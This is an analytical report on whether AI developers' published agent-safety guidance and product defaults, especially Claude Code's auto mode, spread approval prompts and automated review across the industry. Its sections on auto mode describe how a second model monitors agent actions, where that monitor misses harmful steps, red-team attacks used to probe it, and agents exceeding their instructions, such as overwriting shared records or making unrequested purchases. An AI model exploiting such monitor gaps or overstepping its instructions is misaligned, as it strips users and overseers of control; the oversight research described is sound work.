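- For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results.
- For 23, the researchers found no information on testing by third parties.
- Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (In one of their case studies the researchers count only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code.)

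A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute for one about the agent, since an agent's tools, memory and permissions can cause failures that a test of the model alone would miss. Developers had published capability benchmarks for nine of the agents, but Staufer and colleagues noted that these agents often lacked safety evaluations.

Fifteen of the 30 agents referred to an AI safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Ten had no documented framework. But a company can have a general policy without applying the agent guidance described above, so these figures are weak evidence of whether that guidance has spread.

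The findings on approval and stopping are closer to what the guidance recommends. Three command-line agents required explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four others, which the researchers call browser agents, asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents offered a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions as they happen. These counts don't include every agent that asks for approval. HubSpot's Breeze, a business platform, requires approval by default when a customer sets up an agent, but agents that start automatically can then run without it.

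Close competitors can differ in whether they include the same safeguard. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works on its own once the user gives it a task, according to Staufer and colleagues. By then OpenAI had been publicly recommending human approval for two years, and Google for seven months.

Stop controls were more common. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four others could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Shavit and colleagues wanted users to be able to halt particular kinds of action as well as the whole agent, so a basic stop button would do only part of what they wanted.

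In 2023, OpenAI suggested giving each agent an identifier that a third party could demand before a high-stakes interaction. By the end of 2025, only one of the 30 agents, OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent, had adopted something similar. It signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm that they came from it. Six other agents presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. The 2023 proposal was meant to identify the person responsible for an agent, but ChatGPT Agent's signature identifies only the product.

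Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI's and Manus's agents had information in just one. Claude Code's result suggests that Anthropic's commitment to openness affects what it publishes about its own product. All four agent-specific system cards came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies whose guidance is discussed above. However, these are also large developers with more staff to write such documents and more people scrutinising them, which may explain the system cards regardless of whether they published guidance. Despite having information in every field, Claude Code was among eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns.

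### What the Index cannot show

The Index is a single snapshot, taken less than five months after Anthropic published its framework. That may not be long enough for a company to read the advice, redesign a product and document the change, and it is too early to show any effect of the April 2026 follow-up. More importantly, a single snapshot can't show change over time. If 20 agents had a documented stop control at the end of 2025, the number a year earlier could have been 5 or 19.

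The 2024 edition cannot fill this gap. Only nine fields stayed the same in the 2025 edition, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. The researchers also changed the criteria for including an agent and examined fewer agents in greater depth. A difference between the two years could therefore reflect a change in the agents, the questions or the sample.

The Index also records what developers disclose, which may differ from what they do. Staufer and colleagues used "none found" when they found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that a feature was missing. Most of the empty safety fields should be read as "none found". A developer may have tested an agent thoroughly and kept the results private, perhaps because they would help attackers or embarrass the company. Another may describe at length safeguards that barely work. Guidance could therefore change how developers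 act without changing their entries in the Index, or lead them to publish more without making their agents safer.

The Index's sample is also limited to well-known agents, mostly from large companies. It excludes tools that only write code, agents built for a single profession, and agents that companies use internally. Small developers are among those missing, yet they might benefit most from outside advice because they are less likely to have their own safety teams. If guidance works mainly by helping them, the Index would not show it.

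Even with those limits, the Index shows that published guidance had not yet created a norm of openness about safety. More than half of the safety fields were empty for these prominent products.

### Did design advice spread further than safety advice?

The clearest evidence that developers took up Anthropic's guidance concerns the five workflow patterns. *Building Effective Agents with Spring AI (Part 1)* (Tzolov, 2025) appeared in January 2025, about a month after Anthropic described the patterns. It gave developers working code they could adapt for all five, written in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in the Java programming language. Tzolov credited Anthropic, used its descriptions and diagrams, and recommended reading the original first.

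Tzolov's explicit credit is much better evidence that he drew on Anthropic's article than resemblance alone would be. Anthropic said it had seen these patterns in the work of dozens of teams, so many developers who use them may never have read the article. Baeldung, a website of programming tutorials, later also credited Anthropic and implemented the same five patterns in Spring AI.

Tzolov ended his article by recommending that developers start simple, handle errors clearly, validate the output at each step and weigh speed against accuracy. He did not repeat Anthropic's advice to test agents in a sandbox and add guardrails. Baeldung's example uses a model to build software and deploy it to several environments. The code stops if a step returns an error, but it includes no step for a person to approve a deployment.

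Developers may have adopted the useful advice without the safety advice because the safety advice applied less to what they were building. Anthropic attached its warning about sandboxes to agents that direct themselves, while all five patterns are workflows, where the fixed route leaves less to go wrong. Tzolov left more advanced agents for a second article. Baeldung's deployments go to test environments, where a mistake does less damage than in a live service.

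Developers also followed only some of the design advice. Anthropic had suggested starting without a framework, because frameworks can hide what the model receives and make it tempting to add complexity. Baeldung acknowledged this but used a framework anyway, explaining that Java developers use large frameworks everywhere. Both tutorials kept the patterns, which fitted how their readers already worked, and dropped the advice about frameworks because it would have required a change.

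There are good reasons to expect design advice to spread faster than safety advice, although two tutorials for one toolkit cannot establish how far either has spread. A developer who copies a useful design pattern gets a better product straight away and can tell within a day whether it works. A safeguard usually helps by preventing an accident, but every user notices the extra prompt or slower agent that comes with it. Design advice also tends to be more concrete. For example, Anthropic's advice on file paths is more specific than its advice on guardrails.

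If concreteness is a large part of the explanation, companies could help safety advice spread by publishing it as code. OpenAI's approval function is one attempt, and Google has released another, a sample customer service agent that other developers can reuse. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* reports that Google designed the agent on the assumption that an attacker might manipulate it, and placed safeguards outside the model to verify its actions and block dangerous requests. Developers who build on the sample start with these safeguards in place and have to make an effort to remove them. The sample's release does not show that anyone has used it.

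When guidance on making agents work spreads, it can also speed up AI development, which is not good for safety. Tzolov's article, for example, helped Java developers build AI systems more quickly. A company that wants to influence safety by publishing would therefore do better to focus on making the safeguards easy to copy.

### A comparison that could isolate the effect

To find out whether guidance changes what developers do, researchers would need to measure the same agents before and after it appears, and estimate what would have happened without it. They could start by listing some safeguards that the new guidance recommends and some that it leaves out. They would then give every agent the same tasks at regular intervals, such as buying something, deleting a folder, and reading a web page with a hidden instruction in it. They would record the agent's conduct, which the Index did not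 measure, including whether it asked first, what it showed the user and whether it stopped when told to.

Suppose 12 of 30 agents ask before making a payment when the guidance comes out, and 21 do a year later, an increase of nine. Over the same year, a similar safeguard that the guidance did not mention spreads from 10 agents to 16, an increase of six. If both safeguards would have spread to the same number of additional agents without the guidance, the guidance accounts for about three of the nine.

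That assumption could be wrong. Companies tend to recommend safeguards that are already becoming popular, which would make their guidance look more effective than it was. Guidance might also prompt developers to take safety more seriously in general. Both safeguards would then spread faster, and the comparison would underestimate the guidance's effect.

A randomised trial would avoid both problems. Before publishing new guidance, a company could give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of small developers, then test the whole group's agents six months later. Anthropic already works with many teams that build agents, so it could probably recruit enough of them. The trial would not show how rivals such as OpenAI or Google respond, because there are too few of them to randomise and they would probably find out about the guidance anyway.

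For Anthropic, researchers would also have to separate the effect of its guidance from that of its products. Claude Code was already popular when the August 2025 framework came out, so a developer who copied the approval prompt could have learned about it from either. Researchers would learn the most from safeguards that Anthropic had recommended but not built, and from those it had built but not yet written about. If rivals adopted the first kind, publishing was enough to persuade them, but if they adopted only the second, they were probably paying attention to the product.

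Some of this work could still be done for guidance already published. Seven of the agents in the Index, including OpenAI Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, have an open-source framework or harness. Their public version histories should show when a safeguard first appeared, and developers sometimes record why they added it. Researchers could also run versions from before and after August 2025 on the same tasks. The other 23 agents are closed, and outsiders generally cannot go back to old versions, so a fair test of those agents would have to start before the next guidance comes out.

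## What do widely used products change in practice?

A company that sells a popular agent can change practice even if nobody reads its advice. Users may keep the default settings, rivals may copy a design that sells, and other developers may build on the company's components. All three have affected agents to some extent, but some spread safeguards better than others.

### Do users keep the defaults?

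People leave many settings unchanged, so whoever chooses a default also chooses for them. Vonk (2026) writes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default affects even people who have never considered the question. He regarded his own choice of auto mode two months earlier as a different matter.

By default, Claude Code first asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as "purposefully conservative". Enough users stopped approving each action to suggest that defaults are less sticky than people often assume.

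Many Claude Code users have turned off some or all of its permission prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. About 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

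These users were mostly programmers, who are used to changing settings, and the 62% includes anyone who clicked the option even once. Even so, the strict default affected behaviour much less than Claude Code's popularity would suggest. It may also have led some people to turn off the checks altogether. Anthropic reports that one customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were bypassing the checks entirely.

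A default probably lasts longest when it takes little effort from the user. Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. An agent that asks only before making a payment might interrupt its user twice a week, so more people would presumably put up with it.

### From asking each time to automatic review

Anthropic replaced Claude Code's strict default in stages during 2026:

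- In late March, it released auto mode as an optional preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that it was available on Team plans and that an administrator had to approve it first.
- In May, Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced auto mode for the Pro plan. In early June, Anthropic (2026) offered it to customers of three cloud providers, again as an option.
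- On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August.
- By early October, going by the version numbers in Anthropic's release notes, auto mode had become the usual starting mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider.
- On 21 October, Anthropic listed auto mode as on by default in Claude Science. A day later it announced the same change for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week.
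- On 4 November, it made automatic review the default for new agents that customers set up with one of its tools.

Some Claude Code sessions still start in manual mode, which relies on human approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, this applies to organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health records. Scripted runs, which have no user watching, also start this way, and Claude Code blocks any action in them that needs approval unless the developer has arranged a way to approve it. Users who had already saved a different setting keep it, although on several plans Claude Code asks them once whether they want to switch.

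In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model decides whether some actions may go ahead. As Anthropic described it in March, reading and searching need no review, and neither do edits to files inside the project, which a programmer can inspect and undo later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the second model. That model first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

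Anthropic also keeps adding and removing individual permission prompts. In October it made Claude Code ask before running several more kinds of command. On 3 November it made Claude Code also ask before any web or shell request that would send the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, it replaced this prompt with an automatic refusal of one narrow type of command, so that other work would no longer be interrupted. Evidently, a company can add and remove a prompt within a week without changing its published principles.

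### Did Anthropic abandon human control?

Under the August 2025 framework, Claude Code had to ask before modifying code or systems. A year later, by default, it did not.

A critic could fairly say that Anthropic abandoned part of the principle. Under the March design, neither a person nor a second model reviews an edit inside the project before Claude makes it, so most code changes no longer need approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. This is in tension with the company's efforts to train Claude to pause when a situation is ambiguous.

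The intended users also changed. In March, Anthropic said auto mode was for people who would otherwise skip every check, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the effort. It said that for someone who reviewed each action carefully, auto mode was "arguably a regression". Five months later, auto mode became the default for careful users too, unless they had saved a different setting. In September, Anthropic promised users of its merged app, "You keep the final say," in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*. The next month, it announced that, by default, most Claude apps would stop asking for approval of each action.

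A defender could reply that Anthropic kept the principle and found a better way to apply it. The framework focused mainly on high-stakes decisions, and it already let users grant lasting permission for routine tasks. In Anthropic's own tests, the automated check caught many more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they exercise more control over plans, though plans may just be wrong more often. Users can still write rules that require Claude to ask for permission. Anthropic also designed the check never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service, so a person who wants that done has to take responsibility for it.

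The check's mistakes better indicate what users may have lost. In March it let through 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, although Anthropic has since strengthened it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the shared record of earlier work. If Claude had asked, a user who read the question would have known the answer.

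Anthropic therefore gave up the rule it had stated in 2025. If its figures are right, this probably made most Claude Code users safer, because most were not reading the approval prompts closely. The change was worse for users who did read them closely. They can return to manual approval, but only if they notice the change and understand what it means.

Anthropic has not loosened restrictions on every product. The Claude Duet app still asks before consequential actions such as payments. Menow's *Claude peut cliquer dans vos logiciels* reports that on 20 November Anthropic began offering Team and Enterprise customers computer use, in which Claude clicks and types in other programs. The feature stays off until an administrator enables it, and each user must then approve the applications Claude will use. But Claude Code also started with a strict default, so Anthropic may loosen these restrictions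 later.

### Did OpenAI and Google copy Claude Code?

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI released a command-line agent, Codex CLI, that April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. Both later tools prompted users to approve sensitive actions, much as Claude Code did.

This order is consistent with copying, but independent invention is at least as likely. OpenAI's researchers had recommended human approval in 2023, and two months is not long to study a rival's product, build something similar and release it. The precaution is also fairly obvious, because a program that runs commands on someone's computer can destroy their work, and operating systems had prompted people to confirm risky actions for decades.

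The AI Agent Index offers some support for independent invention, because the safeguards Staufer and colleagues recorded at the end of 2025 varied with the type of product. Developers had documented a sandbox or similar isolation for nine of the 30 agents, mostly command-line tools and browser agents. For seven of the 13 business platforms, they described ways for customers to set up their own guardrails but no isolation. Developers facing the same risk may have arrived at the same precaution, but they could also have produced a similar pattern by copying only their closest competitors.

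Some developers did not adopt the design at all. Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent gave users no way to step in once a task had started, although both companies could have copied ChatGPT Agent by then.

Automated review is a less obvious idea than asking the user, so similar features at two companies would be stronger evidence of influence. Anthropic's release notes date the preview of auto mode to the week of 23 March 2026. OpenAI had a similar feature in Codex, called Auto-review, by 17 July, the date of the versions that the testing company Trajectory Labs compared for Anthropic. OpenAI could have released Auto-review long before then, so the test does not establish which company was first.

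Both companies also had reason to build a second model that reviews the agent's actions, because users of Codex and Claude Code faced nearly the same choice between frequent approval prompts and very little oversight. A reviewing model is a natural compromise. OpenAI's 2023 white paper had already proposed monitoring agents automatically, so OpenAI did not need to get the general idea from Anthropic.

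If OpenAI did borrow from Anthropic, or the reverse, the evidence is more likely to be in the details. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewing model and returns control to the user after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total. Another team might well think of hiding the explanations, but it would be much less likely to choose both numbers by chance. Codex's harness is open source, so researchers could check it for such matches.

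A company can also put pressure on a rival by publishing a comparison. In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that hidden instructions succeeded in about 6% of attempts against Codex with Auto-review and in none against Claude Code in auto mode. This result gives OpenAI a reason to improve its product even if its engineers copy nothing. The announcement cannot have prompted the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released about a week earlier, but it could influence later ones.

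### What shared components carry

Developers who build with another company's component get part of its design without imitating it. The components that agents share most widely are models. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that only the large American AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own. If Anthropic trains Claude to ask when instructions are unclear, agents that other companies build on Claude may ask too. Nine of the agents let customers choose between model providers, so the same product may ask more or less often depending on the model the customer chooses.

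This gives a safety-focused company a reason to sell models, but it could do that without selling an agent of its own. It could also release a protocol without one. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, three months before Claude Code.

By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents supported MCP. Six, all business platforms, supported Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. Support is a loose measure of use because, according to Staufer and colleagues, companies often promoted their own connectors over open MCP ones. Still, MCP was about a year old, so support from two-thirds of a group of prominent agents is rapid adoption.

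MCP standardises how an agent's harness communicates with a tool. The harness requests a list of the tool's actions, and the tool returns each action's name, description and required inputs. The model picks an action, the harness sends the request in the agreed format, and the tool carries out the action and returns the result.

A harness that asks for the user's consent does so before it sends a request to a tool. Suppose two companies connect their agents to the same email service through MCP. One agent asks its user to approve each message, and the other sends messages immediately. The email service receives identical requests from both, so it has no way to check whether a person agreed. The 2025 versions of the MCP specification told developers to obtain users' consent before an agent uses a tool, but acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce this. MCP also has a label for destructive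 actions, but a harness can ignore it, and a careless or malicious toolmaker can leave it off.

The format can therefore spread without the safety advice. A developer who gets the format wrong finds out within minutes because the tool does not work, but a product without the consent step still works, and perhaps feels faster, until something goes wrong.

MCP allows a tool to send the user a form to fill in or decline, but even Anthropic did not support this in all its products. Until the end of October 2026, Claude Code sessions running in the cloud cancelled these forms without showing them to anyone, according to Anthropic's release notes. Users of those sessions could not respond until Anthropic built a way to display the forms.

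A popular product can help with the parts of safety that depend on the format. On 6 October, Anthropic made Claude Code use the July 2026 version of MCP by default with tools that run on the user's own computer and support that version. This gives toolmakers a large group of users as a reason to update. If a future version adds a safeguard to the messages themselves, the safeguard could spread in the same way.

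A ready-made harness can spread more safety practices than a protocol can, because it controls what happens before the agent acts. For example, on 4 November Anthropic changed the setup tool that businesses use to build their own agents, and those agents now start with automatic review unless the customer asks for something else. Developers who have never thought about approval therefore get a safeguard, but they also adopt Anthropic's judgement that a person need not approve each risky action.

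### When a popular product lowers the bar

A leading seller can make a weaker practice normal in the same ways. Once people are used to an agent that rarely interrupts them, a rival's approval requests may look like a fault, and the rival will have a commercial reason to remove them. Comet worked without approval requests in 2025, so the practice did not start with Claude Code. But a company that wants to drop approval requests can defend the decision more easily if a developer known for caution has already done so. If courts judge a developer by what is usual in the industry, a popular default could also lower the standard they apply.

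Rivals might also copy only part of the design. Removing a prompt takes little work and immediately makes the product feel better. An automated check takes months to build and test, and uses extra computing each time it runs. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on several plans for that computing. A smaller company might be unable to absorb the cost and could leave the check out.

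Auto mode has considerable commercial appeal. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than others, though some of this difference may exist because the most active programmers adopted it first. A rival would still notice the figure, and the benefit it measures comes from fewer interruptions, which a product without any check could also offer.

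Practices can also spread to places where they fit less well. Programmers usually keep a history of their files, so they can undo many of an agent's mistakes. People who use Claude for office work may have it send emails or change shared records, where mistakes are harder to reverse. Anthropic extended auto mode to most of its apps in October. It said it had used its test results to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that its published data were specifically about Claude Code. Outsiders therefore have much less evidence that the new default is safe for the people least able to judge the agent's actions.

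If a rival's users approve nearly every prompt without reading it, replacing those prompts with a full copy of auto mode would probably make its agent safer. But copying auto mode requires details that using Claude Code does not reveal. Anthropic's March article supplies many of them, including which actions the check reviews, which kinds it blocks, what information it receives and how often it failed, so a competitor that reads it has a reasonable chance of building the safeguard. One that has only tried the product may conclude that Anthropic simply stopped asking users for approval.

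## Does good guidance depend on running a product?

Anthropic built auto mode after seeing Claude Code's users tire of permission prompts, so it could explain in detail how the feature works. If only companies that sell agents can learn such things, everyone else's guidance is guesswork, and a company that wants to give good advice has to sell agents. Anthropic came close to saying this to NIST in March 2026. It wrote that none of its findings about Claude Code's users was "obvious from first principles," and argued that theoretical threat models often fail to predict how people use safety features.

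Permission prompts are a good test of the claim because Anthropic has published usage records, an experiment and a comparison of real sessions, and researchers with no agent to sell have studied the same problem.

### What usage records reveal

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove that they are careless, because most prompts are for routine commands. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads every prompt closely will also approve 97%.

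Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, suggests why users reject far more of Claude's plans (39%) than its commands. Anthropic estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users may examine plans because they have opinions about the goal, and approve commands because they have already left the method to Claude. If so, an agent will get more careful answers by asking about its overall approach than by asking about each step.

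Users' habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversee the agent, but step in when something goes wrong instead of checking each action beforehand.

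Some of this pattern may have other causes. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so even people who wanted an independent agent from the beginning had to change a setting first. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it and, as Anthropic acknowledges, may attempt harder tasks that require more correction.

Anthropic told NIST that experienced users engage less with permission prompts and interrupt the agent more, and that a reasonable theory would have predicted the opposite on both counts. Anthropic was right about interruptions, since earlier research on automation had found that people monitor a reliable system less closely, which suggests they would interrupt it less. But research on security warnings had already found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, so anyone who knew that work could have predicted approval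 fatigue before coding agents existed.

The interruptions are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting Claude was to give it missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, similarly found that 65% had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky command. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards.

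Only an agent that people use for months can generate records like these. But any seller could have collected them, and once they are public, an organisation can base guidance on them without selling anything.

### An experiment that needed no customers

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

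The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that auto mode let through. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone, and missed 110. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

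These results call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing fewer prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake had no consequences for them. A developer whose company's database was at stake might read more closely. But knowing that they were being watched may have made the testers more careful than usual. The 89% covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so a fair comparison also requires knowing how often each method stops harmless work.

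The experiment required an agent, participants and a list of dangerous commands, but no customers. A university or a government institute could have used an open-source agent to find out how often people miss such commands. Only testing auto mode itself would have required Anthropic's cooperation or a paid account.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a smaller study of this kind without institutional or employer sponsorship. Yan collected the data on 4 and 5 August, just before Anthropic published its results. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

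- People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.
- Other participants had help from a model that let routine actions through and referred the rest to them. They blocked 53.9%.
- A final group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%, mainly because they had told the assistant to ask them and then said yes.

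Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, probably too few to cause much fatigue, and the prompts were written in plain language. Some of the unrequested actions were also mild or even welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

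The study still suggests that an automated check may achieve little if it spots a problem but leaves the decision to a person. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved them 46% of the time. Yan also found that over 94% of the necessary actions went ahead with either human approval or model review, so participants were not blocking the unrequested actions simply by refusing everything.

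Studies like this are cheap. Yan paid $10 per participant, or $1,130 for the 113 people in the analysis. At that rate, 1,053 participants would cost about $10,500. Long sessions with professional testers would cost more, but a government institute could afford even ten times as much.

### Harm in real sessions

For its third piece of evidence, Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions that rated 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

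These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 sessions are seriously harmful in both modes, and the system flags all of them. If it flags a total of 159 sessions per 100,000 under manual approval and 417 under auto mode, the percentages will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally dangerous.

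Anthropic also did not assign sessions to modes at random. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have been more skilled, or may have used it for safer tasks. Using a model as the grader adds another source of error, especially when it has to judge what the user really asked for.

A seller can run a better test by giving new users different defaults at random. A large customer could do the same. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a health care company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Garner could have started with a random half, although serious accidents are rare enough that a group of that size might not have had any.

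This makes the frequency of serious accidents the hardest thing to learn without a popular product. An outside auditor could select and grade the sessions more independently than Anthropic did, but only an agent used by millions of people produces enough sessions to examine.

It is easier to learn how accidents happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (April 2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt lacked the information they needed to make an informed decision. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Such reports can't show how common accidents are, because people rarely report sessions that go well, but they are enough to support recommending that prompts describe what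 a command will do to the user's files.

### What outside researchers found, and when

Outside researchers have mostly confirmed that people tire of approving actions, but they have also found things that can't be learned from approval rates. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default.

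However, people may overestimate how careful they are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed defects that made the automated checks fail, but they often missed defects when the checks passed, while remaining highly confident. This challenges the idea that experienced users can replace approval with monitoring, because a leaked password may produce no visible error to prompt them to step in.

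Wu and colleagues found that being careful about code does not make people careful about actions. 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%), even after accounting for how much they used agents. Warning people about accidents may therefore do little good. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were more careful about several types of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

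Other researchers have worked on how often an agent should ask. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard that refers five hundred actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer gets tired and starts approving everything. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (September 2025) described an experiment in which people supervised OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent, on websites with manipulative designs. The researchers didn't need to sell their own browsing agent to run it.

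| Research | When | What the researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* | Published September 2025 | Another company's agent and recruits |
| Anthropic on autonomy | Published February 2026 | Usage records from a popular agent and from customers' agents |
| *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* | Published April 2026 | Reports of problems with existing agents |
| *Oversight Has a Capacity* | Published June 2026 | A test system that the researchers built |
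| Salerno and colleagues | Interviews June to August 2026, then a survey | People who already used agents |
| Yan | Data from 4–5 August 2026 | A simulated assistant and recruits |
| Anthropic on its testers | Published 7 August 2026 | A coding agent and recruits |
| Wu and colleagues | Survey August to September 2026 | People who already used agents |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Published October 2026 | A coding agent, recruits, and eye-tracking and heart-rate sensors |

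Anthropic published early evidence about long-term habits, and its dataset is far larger than anyone else's. But outsiders described approval fatigue in agents only a month or two later, and Yan's experiment was under way before Anthropic released its own. By the middle of 2026, a company relying entirely on outside research would have had good reason to recommend fewer, clearer prompts.

That research still depended on somebody selling agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 79% of respondents used Claude Code, and that paper and Salerno and colleagues' both cited figures from Anthropic. If nobody had sold coding agents, Wu and colleagues would have had no experienced users to survey. But the adviser and the seller can be different organisations.

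Outsiders have also improved the safeguards. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work to see which ones auto mode missed. Anthropic then gave the automated check more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The check's miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also fell on the attacks Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic. Apollo needed access to the safeguard but no customers of its own. Anthropic also told NIST that the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested several Claude models before release, and that the testing had materially improved them.

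### Starting with a thousand users

A limited release falls between laboratory testing and mass sale. Anthropic released Claude in Chrome to only about a thousand subscribers at first because it regarded web browsing as an unusually hostile environment for an agent. It later opened the product to all paying users, but still described it as a research preview in March 2026.

A thousand people are enough to measure common behaviour. If each of them answers one prompt and 97% approve, the true approval rate among similar users is probably within about one percentage point of that. A limited release can also reveal changes in habits if it lasts long enough, since someone who starts five sessions a day will reach 750 in five months.

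It matters which thousand people the company chooses. Anthropic said it wanted its most experienced users to get Claude in Chrome first. This was a sensible precaution, because they were probably better at noticing problems. But Claude Code's experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, so they are a poor guide to how a beginner will respond to a request for approval. A company that wanted to advise others on protecting beginners would need to add some beginners later, perhaps with an agent that could not spend money or send messages.

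A company could also stop at this stage. It would learn much less about rare accidents and give up most of the revenue, but real tasks would provide evidence that laboratory studies can't.

### Getting the records without selling the agent

Outsiders can learn some things from an agent's code alone. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it, without giving the agent any tasks. But outsiders can't learn about approval rates or accidents without records from whoever sells the agent.

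A law could require sellers to publish these figures, or to give approved researchers access to anonymised sessions. Users could also share their own records. Many of the examples in Anthropic's study of expertise come from SWE-chat, a public dataset of sessions with coding agents. People who volunteer their sessions may not be typical, but outsiders can examine the sessions directly instead of relying on a company's summary.

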